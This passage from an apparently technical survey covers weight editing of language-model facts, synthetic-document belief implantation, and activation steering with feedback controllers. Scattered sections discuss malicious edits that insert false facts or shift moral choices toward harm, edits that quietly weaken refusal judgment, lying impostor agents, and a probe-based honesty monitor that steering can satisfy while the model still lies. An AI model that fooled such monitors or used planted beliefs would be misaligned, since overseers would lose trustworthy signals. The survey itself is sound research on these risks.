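$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the existing keys and values, $k_*$ is the key for the subject, and $v_*$ is the new value. In words, the new matrix must return the new value for this subject and should disturb everything else as little as possible. The solution is

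$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. They compute $k_*$ by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random openings, so that it doesn't depend on the preceding words. They find $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt about the Space Needle's location, while keeping the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.

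Suppose keys and values held only two numbers each, and the two numbers in a value counted toward Seattle and Paris. Let the matrix and the Space Needle's key be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W k_* = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the answer is Seattle. The edit should produce (0, 2) instead. Suppose also that ordinary text uses the first number of the key more heavily, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives

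$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.6\\ 0.4 & 1.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat W k_* = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. A Seattle landmark with the key (1, 0) gets the value (0.6, 0.4), so the model still places it in Seattle, but one with the key (0, 1) gets (−0.6, 1.6), so the model places it in Paris too. The formula changes the values less for the kind of key that is common in ordinary text than for rarer ones.

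ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT inserts a batch and spreads the change over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that each layer supplies the remaining gap between the current state and the target, divided by the number of layers left. With a gap of 12 and four layers left, the first layer would supply 3, the next a third of the remaining 9, and so on.

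### What counts as a successful edit

Published success rates for these methods are often above 95%, and much of that comes from generous scoring. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 ordinary quiz-style questions and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Under the usual scoring, the six methods they tested on three models succeeded about 96% of the time. When Llama-2-7B had to write its own answers, the average success rate was 38.5%.

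That average includes two methods that add separate memory modules to the model, one of which succeeded on only 1.2% of questions. The locate-and-edit methods did better. ROME scored 58.5%, down from 95.5% under the usual rules, and MEMIT scored 55.2%, down from 92.9%.

One cause is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer token by token. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the tester replaces it with "Horacio" before asking for the next token, so the mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. The usual scoring also gives credit for partly correct answers, and the test often uses the same prompt as the edit.

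Cutting off the reply at the length of the correct answer matters even more. ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 95.4% when replies were cut off this way and 47.8% when the model ran until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first physics laureate and then kept repeating his name. A person could still use that answer, but it would be no use to an agent that had to copy it into a form.

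### A thousand edits

The same study tested edits made one after another. After 1,000 single edits with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer on the new answer, the average was 40.5%. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama-3-8B in five batches of 20. The first batch was successful initially, but its success rate fell sharply with each further batch, and the later batches were less successful from the start.

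Overlap between keys can produce this kind of collapse. Suppose the key for a subject that was never edited overlaps every edited key by a tenth, so that each edit shifts the subject's value by a tenth of a full edit. After 100 edits in unrelated directions, the shifts partly cancel and add up to about one full edit ($0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$). If all the shifts point the same way, they add up to ten full edits. The model then loses its knowledge of the subject, even though no edit targeted it.

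Researchers disagree about where the damage matters. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) blames distortion of the dominant directions of the weight matrices, which general abilities depend on, and reports that filtering out changes to those directions helps. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look at the weakest directions of the model's activations. They define the relative change along direction $k$ as

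$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the shift that an edit causes along that direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the activations along it over $n$ inputs. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction carries about 128 million times as much signal as the weakest, so the same shift is that many times larger in relative terms along the weakest. But Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions mean anything, and a huge relative change to a direction that later layers ignore would do no harm. The account based on dominant directions has the advantage that protecting them improved the results.

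### AlphaEdit and its limit

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes some interference impossible instead of merely discouraging it. It collects the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions that these keys practically never use, called their null space. It then restricts every edit to that space with a projection $P$, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0 \quad \text{because} \quad P K_0 = 0.$$

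In the two-number example, suppose all the preserved keys have the form $(x, 0)$. The edit may then use only the second number, and the new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit still places the Space Needle in Paris, and the landmark with the key (1, 0) keeps its old value exactly. The one with the key (0, 1) now gets (−1, 2), which is further off than before. The guarantee covers only the preserved keys, so the whole change has to fall in directions those keys don't cover.

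Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and confirmed most of the results for 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. Even there, the score for leaving neighbouring facts alone fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on Llama-3-8B. They then went on to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one:

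| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A model that had lost all trace of both answers would favour the new one about half the time, so the figures near 50% are what chance would produce and don't mean that half the edits survived. Oddly, GPT-J fell to chance and then recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the test.

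Their tests of other abilities make it more credible that the edits really damaged the model, at least for Llama-3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with the sharpest drop after about 5,000 edits. It also became worse at judging which requests to refuse from about that point, so someone who edits only facts could weaken a safeguard without noticing. The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although their probability scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the edits or the public code caused this.

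### From thousands of edits to millions

Some newer methods remain usable far beyond this point. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the most durable ones share a step called lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the method computes the direction in which the layer's output should move. It subtracts the running average of all such directions so far, divides by their running spread, and then works out the weight change. Subtracting the average removes the part of the direction that all edits share, which would add up fastest in the overlap example.

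The table compares recall of the edited facts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 20,000 edits from each of three datasets. StableEdit is Ma and colleagues' own method, and it builds on UltraEdit:

| Method | ZsRE | FEVER | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 95.4% | 85.7% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 97.9% | 88.9% |

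AlphaEdit has no single limit on the number of edits, because its results vary so much between datasets. On Mistral-7B, it scored zero on all three datasets.

Normalisation also reverses the usual effect of a long history of edits. Later edits worked better when the model had already received the earlier ones, because the running averages had become more accurate. When Ma and colleagues removed normalisation from StableEdit on Mistral-7B, recall fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as for the unedited model. The edits in that test had no effect, but they didn't damage the model.

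After 500,000 edits, StableEdit's recall was 71–75% on three models, and 65–68% when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated questions rose after editing, for example from 41.6% to 56.5% on Mistral-7B. Preserving what the models already knew can't raise accuracy by itself, so the edits probably also taught them something about how to answer this type of question.

There is much less evidence that other abilities survive. Ma and colleagues tracked five standard language tasks only up to 30,000 edits, though their largest run had 2 million. Scores stayed close to those of the unedited model. *UltraEdit* (2025) also reached 2 million edits but, because of the cost, used a second model to judge answers on only one smaller dataset. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, shows selected examples of early edits that survive 20,000 later ones, but these can't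 establish how often early edits survive.

The numbers shrink again under stricter conditions. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits about the same subject and tests whether the model can use them when following instructions. The paper's own method scored 67.3% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40. These tests use different facts and scoring from the large ones, so the gap between 40 edits and 2 million doesn't measure either method. It does mean that "supports a million edits" refers to recall on one kind of question.

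### Conclusions that don't follow

An agent usually needs the consequences of a fact and rarely needs to recite the fact itself. If the Space Needle is in Paris, then it is in France, and a visitor would pay for a ticket in euros. After an edit, a model can correctly answer "Paris" and still tell the visitor to bring dollars. This can happen because the objective used to find $v_*$ rewarded "Paris" as the answer to a question about location and included nothing about money.

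Researchers built tests for this problem in 2023. In MQuAKE, they edit one or more facts in a model and then ask multi-hop questions, which combine the edited facts with facts the model already knows. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model edited when Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister. The model may name Sunak when asked for the prime minister but fail to name the prime minister's wife. Cohen and colleagues called the changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects, and tested whether edits produced them. The failure has persisted since then. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) still starts from a model that knows the new prime minister but not the prime minister's party.

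Gao and colleagues measured the gap on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with realistic updates such as a new company head, and with fictional people so that the model couldn't already know the answers. These are the results when the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning:

| Method | Reworded question about the fact | Multi-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7% | 3.0% |
| MEMIT | 61.7% | 3.6% |
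| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the fact | 100% | 86.5% |
| Training on multi-hop questions | 99.4% | 93.8% |

With the original wording, AlphaEdit recalled over 90% of the facts. The locate-and-edit methods fail in this table, but plain fine-tuning on the same facts reached 86.5%, so changing weights doesn't always produce isolated facts. However, fine-tuning scored less than 24% on multi-hop questions about MQuAKE's own counterfactual edits, so its success depends partly on how natural the update is.

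The last row is Gao and colleagues' own method. They wrote a background story for each new fact and had the model answer multi-hop questions with the story in context. They then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers, mostly without the story. The copy had to use the new fact as a step toward another answer, which no locate-and-edit objective requires.

The gap between direct recall and multi-hop accuracy remains even after very large numbers of edits. About 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B with StableEdit raised direct recall from 39% to 79%, but raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by only about 7 points, to 37%. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds the same pattern when the edits insert false facts, and a wider gap in smaller models.

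*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests that some edits don't store a fact at all. Edited models still tended to give the edited answer when the question was negated. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might answer "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is not. An edit that only links a subject to a word can pass a recall test, but an agent that reasons from it can go wrong when the question takes a different form.

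### Training on synthetic documents

A slower alternative is to train the model on thousands of invented documents in which the new fact is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and prompting on Llama-3.3-70B. Their 24 false claims ranged from plausible ones about recent events to absurd ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

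The tests required much more than recall. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. Training on documents usually changed the answers to match the claim, except when the claim was absurd. Prompting worked well here too. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often conveying only one aspect of the claim.

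The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed to replace one short object with another. Slocum and colleagues had to split each detailed story into single sentences and rewrite them in the form AlphaEdit needs. With long phrases, the key at the end of the subject also reflects the surrounding words, so the edit attaches to the wrong thing. Adding more rewrites of each sentence didn't help. The comparison is still relevant because most of what someone would want an agent to know is more like a story than a single pair of words.

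Slocum and colleagues then challenged the model in two ways. In one test, they told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept to the claim, prompted models often gave it up, and AlphaEdit again did badly. Some of the new knowledge was still inconsistent. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

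Document training takes more resources and has side effects. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of generating the documents at about $80 per claim, before any training, while StableEdit takes about a tenth of a second per edit on a smaller model. Without precautions, the trained models brought up the new claim in answers to distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special tag reduced this but did not eliminate it. Over a long task, an agent would have many chances to bring up the claim where it is irrelevant.

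### When the model reasons first

Gao and colleagues found that locate-and-edit methods had particular trouble with multi-hop questions when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering. Written reasoning could help an edited model by letting it start from the new fact and work one step at a time, but each extra sentence is also another chance for the old fact to reappear, and the rest of the reasoning can then build on it.

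Facts from document training held up better on the same model. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to question its own knowledge and look for contradictions. More thinking did not consistently weaken the six false claims they tested. The model sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice, then settled on the false figure of 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early on, so the version of the fact it writes first may matter most.

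Evidence in the model's input can also override an edit. *CRANE* (2026) edits reasoning models that take images as input. In one of its examples, the edit passes the usual test, but when the model reasons freely, it rejects the new fact because the image contradicts it. An agent faces a similar conflict whenever a file it opens or a tool result contradicts an edit. Rejecting the edit would bring back the original error if the edit was a correction and the file is out of date, but it would help if the edit was wrong.

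Retrieval, which looks up the relevant fact and puts it in the prompt, is a simpler way to update facts than editing weights. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods, varying the number of edits and the complexity of the facts, and included models built for reasoning. Retrieval did better in every condition. It also doesn't change the weights, so even thousands of updates can't degrade the model, but the collection of facts has to remain available and the search has to find the right entry.

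### Editing what an agent does

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to moral choices. An edit links a described situation to an action, or an action to the verdict that it is right or wrong, instead of linking the Space Needle to a city. The benchmark has 1,001 scenarios, from everyday manners to dilemmas with no clear answer. ROME and a form of fine-tuning usually changed the choice in the edited scenario, toward both good and harmful behaviour.

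A single edit also changed how well the model did on other moral questions. This is an off-target effect by Huang and colleagues' own definition of the task, which requires the model to behave as before on every input outside the edit. They nevertheless present it as a second success, because one edit can shift a model's behaviour broadly. A person who corrected one decision of an agent could therefore change many others without knowing which.

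Each of Huang and colleagues' tests is one written scenario followed by one answer, although the paper calls the edited models agents. The model doesn't use tools or face the results of its choices, and the paper leaves more complex environments for later work. Slocum and colleagues' tasks, such as programming the oven, are closer to agent work because they involve tools and realistic requirements. But each task is separate, and neither study follows an edit through a long run.

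### Permanent weights, occasional effect

Like the single-neuron edit in the first section, a ROME edit amounts to a steering vector that acts only some of the time. When the edited layer receives a key $k$, the edit changes its output by

$$\hat W k - W k = \Lambda \cdot \big((C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k\big).$$

The edit adds a steering vector, $\Lambda$, whose strength depends on how well the current key matches the edited one. That strength is close to zero at most tokens, so over a long conversation the edit puts far fewer altered states into the cache than a steering vector of fixed strength would. The edit also remains when the model restarts.

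The same formula shows why a permanent edit can work only some of the time. If someone asks which famous towers stand in Paris, the words "Space Needle" don't appear, so the match is weak and the edit contributes almost nothing. The edited weights stay the same throughout a task, but the agent may reach the fact by a different route at step 900 than at step 1. If an edit is too weak, an experimenter can strengthen it only by editing again, and every further edit risks interference.

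A test on the invoice agent could measure this directly. Suppose researchers edit the agent's weights to encode the fact that a certain supplier now bills in euros. Over 300 invoices, some steps would require the currency, others a converted amount, and others a decision that depends on the converted amount, such as whether to ask for approval. A few old files would still list the currency as dollars. Comparing runs of the same job with the edit, with the fact in the prompt instead, and with neither would show whether the edit fails more often late in the run, or only at the steps that need a longer inference.

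## Adjusting the dose while a task runs

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cup over a 30 cm box and set it down on the other side. Without steering, the arm lifts the cup to 20 cm and then lowers it to 0. Each unit of an "upward" steering vector adds 2 cm to the cup's height at every moment, so the arm needs a dose above 5 to clear the box. But the cup topples if the arm lets go of it from higher than 5 cm, so the dose must be below 2.5 when the arm puts it down. No single dose meets both requirements, so fixed steering fails.

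A longer task usually has more phases, so one dose is less likely to suit them all. The invoice agent has the same problem if steering should make it cautious when it renames a file and quick when it searches for one. An experimenter could write a schedule by hand, such as a dose of 6 until the cup is past the box and 0 afterward, but only for a task whose phases are known in advance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that choosing even a single dose still takes trial and error. Feedback steering is meant to derive the schedule from measurements made during the run.

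### From an error to a dose

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried this on simulated robots with a method called CTRL-STEER. At each step, the software measures the quantity to be controlled, such as the arm's height $c_t$, and subtracts it from a target $c^*$ to get the error $e_t = c^* - c_t$. It then sets the dose to

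$$\alpha_t = P\,e_t + I\,(e_0 + e_1 + \cdots + e_t) + D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

Engineers call this a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up all the errors so far, so the dose keeps growing if the arm stays too low. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change, and cuts the dose when the error is shrinking fast so that the arm doesn't overshoot. Babu and colleagues set the three constants to 4, 0.5 and 1, and kept the dose between 0 and 20.

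To see the formula at work, measure height in units of 10 cm and suppose the target is 4. The arm starts at 1, so the error is 3, and there is no earlier error to compare it with:

$$\alpha_0 = 4(3) + 0.5(3) + 0 = 13.5.$$

The arm rises to 3. The error is now 1, and the dose drops sharply:

$$\alpha_1 = 4(1) + 0.5(3+1) + 1(1-3) = 4.$$

The controller has worked so far, but now the arm is past the box and lowers the cup to a height of 1. If the target is still 4, the error is 3 again, and the dose becomes $12 + 3.5 + 2 = 17.5$. The controller then pushes upward hardest while the arm is putting the cup down. If the target had dropped to 1 for this phase, the dose would have been 1.

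Feedback can therefore compensate for an arm that responds more or less than expected, but the formula doesn't account for the phase of the task, so something else has to change the target. CTRL-STEER kept the target fixed for the whole run at twice the starting height, a height no unsteered run exceeded, so its PID controller had this weakness. The researchers also trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, partly because the PID controller only reacts to errors and doesn't plan for the end of the task.

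### Fixed doses on four sets of robot tasks

The robot ran on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the arm's next movement. Babu and colleagues steered it by overwriting the activations of ten neurons with the dose. (A dose of 0 therefore silences those neurons, which isn't the same as leaving the model alone.) They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, and made 20 attempts at each task. These are the success rates with fixed steering:

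| Suite | Unsteered | Height, dose 10 | Height, dose 20 | Speed, dose 10 | Speed, dose 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 58% | 51% | 10% | 44% | 1.5% |
| Spatial | 78% | 84% | 25% | 65.5% | 1% |
| Goal | 77.5% | 77% | 41% | 59% | 2.5% |
| Object | 72% | 73% | 33.5% | 63% | 2.5% |

The two height columns look like good evidence that steering does more damage on longer tasks. At dose 20, the long suite lost 83% of its successes, compared with 47% to 68% for the others. At dose 10, success on long tasks fell to 51% while the other suites held steady or improved. With 200 attempts per condition, though, a seven-point gap could be chance.

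With speed steering, however, the long and goal suites lost the same share of their successes at dose 10, about 24%. At dose 20, nearly every attempt failed regardless of task length.

The suites also differ in more than length. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the object and spatial tasks consist of picking something up and putting it somewhere, while the goal tasks also include pushing objects and operating a stove. Variety might therefore weaken control just as length might. Babu and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA separately for each suite, so comparing the suites means comparing four sets of weights as well.

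Some of the extra loss on long tasks could arise because most of them have two parts that must both succeed, such as putting two groceries in a basket, or putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. The three shorter suites averaged 75.8% without steering. At that rate, two short tasks in a row would both succeed 57% of the time, and the long suite's actual rate was 58%. With height steering at dose 20, the shorter suites averaged 33%, which gives 11% for two in a row, and the actual rate was 10%. On this reading, steering did no more damage to each part of a long task than to a short task. The same calculation works less well at dose 10, where it predicts 61% for height and 39% for speed, against actual rates of 51% and 44%. It can't settle the question, but the drop to 10% could have happened without control weakening over time.

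### Did feedback steer well, or only steer less?

With feedback, success on LIBERO stayed close to the unsteered level. To judge how well the steering worked, Babu and colleagues added up how far the arm was above a threshold height over the whole run. The table shows the change in this measure relative to the unsteered model, along with the success rates for height steering:

| Suite | Success, unsteered | Success, PID | Success, learned | Height measure, PID | Height measure, learned |
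|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 58% | 54% | 57% | +2% | 0% |
| Spatial | 78% | 75% | 79.5% | +2% | +8% |
| Goal | 77.5% | 79% | 82% | +1% | −7% |
| Object | 72% | 76% | 77% | +1% | +5% |

The PID controller barely changed the arm's average height, moving it by at most 4 mm in any suite, and the differences in the last two columns are small compared with the variation between attempts. A controller that leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged will preserve its success rate, so at least part of the advantage over dose 20 came from steering less.

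Fixed steering hardly controlled height either. At dose 20 the arm's average height fell in all four suites, by 11 cm on long tasks and by 1 or 2 cm on the others. The height measure rose on the long and spatial suites, but it is a total, and a failed run can keep adding to it until time runs out.

The choice of neurons may explain the weak effect. Babu and colleagues looked for neurons related to motion in general by matching each neuron's output to the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", then removed unsuitable ones by hand and kept ten. The PID controller gives all ten the same value, so turning up "up" also turns up "down", which seems poorly suited to lifting an arm.

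Babu and colleagues didn't compare feedback with a fixed dose equal to its average, which would have been a fairer test. In another kind of language model, *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback beat a fixed dose with the same average, but only where no single dose suited every example.

The closest thing to such a test in the robot study is a task-by-task breakdown in which the fixed method used its best dose for each task. With height steering, it then succeeded 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 73.9% for the learned controller and 71.0% for PID. Picking the best dose after seeing the results gives the fixed method an unfair advantage, but the breakdown still suggests that much of the damage came from too high a dose rather than a constant one.

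The study's illustration is a task much like the cup and the box, in which the arm has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. In the pictured runs, the arm lifts the mug too high under fixed steering and hits the top of the microwave, but places it inside when the learned controller lowers the dose. Over 20 attempts, however, the unsteered model, the best fixed dose, PID and the learned controller all succeeded exactly half the time.

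The results on BridgeData V2, a second set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, are much better evidence for feedback:

| Condition | Height measure | Success, height | Average speed (cm/s) | Success, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2 | 40% | 16.9 | 40% |
| Fixed dose 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID | 47.3 | 46% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Learned | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

Here both controllers raised the height measure about as much as fixed steering did, and success rose slightly instead of collapsing. For speed, the learned controller produced about half of fixed steering's increase, and PID about a quarter. So feedback can increase the target effect while the task still succeeds, but the comparison didn't include a lower fixed dose, which might have done the same.

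### What the learned controller learned

Babu and colleagues trained the second controller separately for each task, with a reward for height or speed at every step and a bonus for completing the task. Its inputs are the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, the previous doses and how much of the run has passed. They don't include the arm's height, so during a run the controller applies a pattern it learned from earlier attempts instead of calculating an error. That pattern could include lowering the dose around the time a mug usually reaches the microwave.

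Learning the controller avoids the moving-target problem, but it requires many practice runs on the same task. It also makes steering a model harder to distinguish from training it. On the goal suite, the learned controller raised success from 77.5% to 82% while the height measure fell, so it may have improved performance on the tasks without steering the arm upward. Training also depended on starting from the PID controller's doses. Without them, success under speed steering averaged 71%, about the same as with no steering.

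One of the study's most striking results is doubtful. Babu and colleagues report that the learned controller raised success on long tasks to 66.5% under speed steering, but the ten tasks in their breakdown average 58%, the same as the unsteered rate. An invoice agent that gets a new kind of job every week would need a controller that also works on jobs it wasn't trained on, which Babu and colleagues leave to future work.

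### Moving toward stored examples

Khayatan and colleagues steered speed and vertical movement in two other robot models, SmolVLA and π0.5, and got more transferable control by changing how the activations move. In the part of SmolVLA that produces movements, a linear classifier could separate fast states from slow ones with nearly 100% accuracy. Yet adding a vector didn't reliably change the speed, and vectors for speeding up and slowing down often had the same effect. Khayatan and colleagues argue that the fast and slow states form clouds of different shapes. Adding a vector shifts a cloud without changing its shape, so it can't turn one into the other.

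Their method, DiMaS, learns a map from one cloud to the other instead. To slow a robot down, it starts with stored examples of fast and slow states and works out how to match them so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. During a run, a classifier checks whether the current state already looks slow. If it does, nothing happens. Otherwise the method finds the nearest stored fast state, looks up its slow counterpart $T$, and moves the current state part of the way there:

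$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, T.$$

The fraction $\alpha$ acts as the dose. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves the state all the way, which controlled speed but could make the robot fail, so the researchers normally used 0.5.

On the same ten long tasks that Babu and colleagues used, DiMaS slowed the arm significantly while success fell only from 96% to 90%. Babu and colleagues' fixed dose of 10 had cut success from 58% to 44%, but the two losses aren't directly comparable because their model was much less reliable even without the dose, and they were speeding the arm up. DiMaS also usually kept its effect on tasks it hadn't learned from, including tasks from a different suite. It was least consistent on the goal suite, which has the most varied tasks, and this is another reason to consider variety separately from length.

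However, DiMaS applies the same rule in every phase of a task. When Khayatan and colleagues used it to reduce vertical movement on the object suite, the arm stayed too low to lift things into the basket. This is the reverse of the cup problem, and the classifier can't solve it because it detects only whether the arm is moving vertically, not whether it needs to. The researchers say the next step is learning when to intervene.

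In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use an allowed range instead of a single target. A linear probe reads the property from the model's activations, and the controller makes the smallest change that brings the reading into the range. If the range is 2 to 5, a reading of 1 goes up to 2, a reading of 6 comes down to 5, and a reading of 3 doesn't change. They report that the method helped π0.5 stay within its limits in LIBERO and on a real robot while still completing its tasks, and added only about 1% to the computation.

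Khayatan and colleagues dispute this. Their own version of the method had inconsistent effects, and they object that the original has to pause the intervention to preserve success. The second objection seems weak, since the intervention should pause once the arm has cleared the box. Deciding when to pause is harder. Buurmeijer and colleagues add that some properties, such as how the robot will eventually grip an object, may not be readable early in a run, and that later steering can't undo a choice the robot has already carried out.

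### Feedback inside a language model

One feedback controller for language models, described in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025), applies the PID formula from layer to layer instead of from one moment to the next. The error is the average difference, at each layer, between activations for desired and undesired examples. The paper shows that ordinary steering corresponds to the proportional term alone, which leaves some of the error uncorrected. The integral term removes more of it but tends to overshoot, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot.

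This produced better vectors. On Llama-3-8B, the share of toxic completions fell from 5.8% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for the closest earlier method, and accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by less than a point. But the researchers computed all the errors beforehand on training examples. Each layer gets the same vector whatever happens during the task, so a conversation that drifts at turn 15 gets no extra correction.

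*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) comes closer to feedback during a run. At each layer, its correction depends on how far the current activation is from the desired reading. However, the method plans these corrections for a single pass through the layers, so it doesn't account for how a correction at the current token will affect the tokens the model writes later.

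### A different dose for each token

A simpler approach is to read each token's state and decide how much steering it needs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used two rules of this kind in the compassion and honesty tests described earlier. Let $\rho$ be a token's reading along a steering direction $d$ of length 1, and let $m$ be the boundary between, say, honest and dishonest states. Both rules leave tokens above the boundary alone. Below it, the first rule moves the reading to a fixed value $s$ on the honest side, and the second reflects it across the boundary:

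$$h' = h + (s-\rho)\,d \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m-\rho)\,d.$$

Suppose the boundary is 0, $s$ is 3 and $\alpha$ is 1. A token with a reading of −5 gets a push of 8 from the first rule and 10 from the second. A token at −0.1, which might be harmless, gets 3.1 from the first and only 0.2 from the second.

The results fit this difference. The reflecting rule preserved the models' general abilities best and caused the least repetition in long conversations. The fixed-value rule did nearly as well except when it steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* attributes the lower exam scores in that case to unnecessary steering, because the model's states for ordinary text, such as exam questions, lie close to the honesty boundary or below it.

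The same direction also worked in settings very different from those it came from. In the social deduction game Among Us, language models play crew members and impostors, and the impostors have to lie to win. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49% to 95% with the fixed-value rule and to 80% with the reflecting one. Control clearly lasted through a long interaction that rewarded lying. But the impostors' task was to win, so we can't tell from this result whether an agent can stay honest and still do its work.

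Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision about when to steer from the choice of steering method. For each layer they train a classifier to estimate the probability $g$ that a state belongs to unwanted text, and they scale the intervention by that probability. For an ordinary steering vector, this gives

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v,$$

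so a token with a 5% chance of being toxic gets a twentieth of the dose. The method also has a bit of feedback built in, because steering in earlier layers changes what the later classifiers read. If the early layers have already moved a state away from toxicity, the later ones steer it less. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report less toxicity for a given loss of ability than with uniform steering or three other selective methods. The gate in the attention-level steering described earlier serves a similar purpose.

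Zhao and colleagues, who built steering vectors from agents' past runs, also reset the dose as the agent writes, using the limit on changes to next-token probabilities mentioned earlier. This limits disruption at each token, which a long run needs. But the limit doesn't depend on whether the agent is behaving as intended, so it can restrain the dose but can't guide the agent on its own.

### Finding a sensor for honesty

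A robot arm's height is measured from the position of its joints, so steering can't change the reading without moving the arm. There is no comparable measurement for honesty. The obvious substitute is a probe on the model's activations, as in the per-token methods, but steering changes those activations directly. The controller can therefore bring the probe's reading to its target while the model continues to lie.

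Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, works out how large the remaining error can be. Suppose the controller keeps pushing along one direction until the probe reports no error, and that both the probe and the true property respond linearly. The true error is then

$$e = -m_0 - \rho\,\hat e_0, \qquad \rho = \frac{g_T - g_E}{g_E},$$

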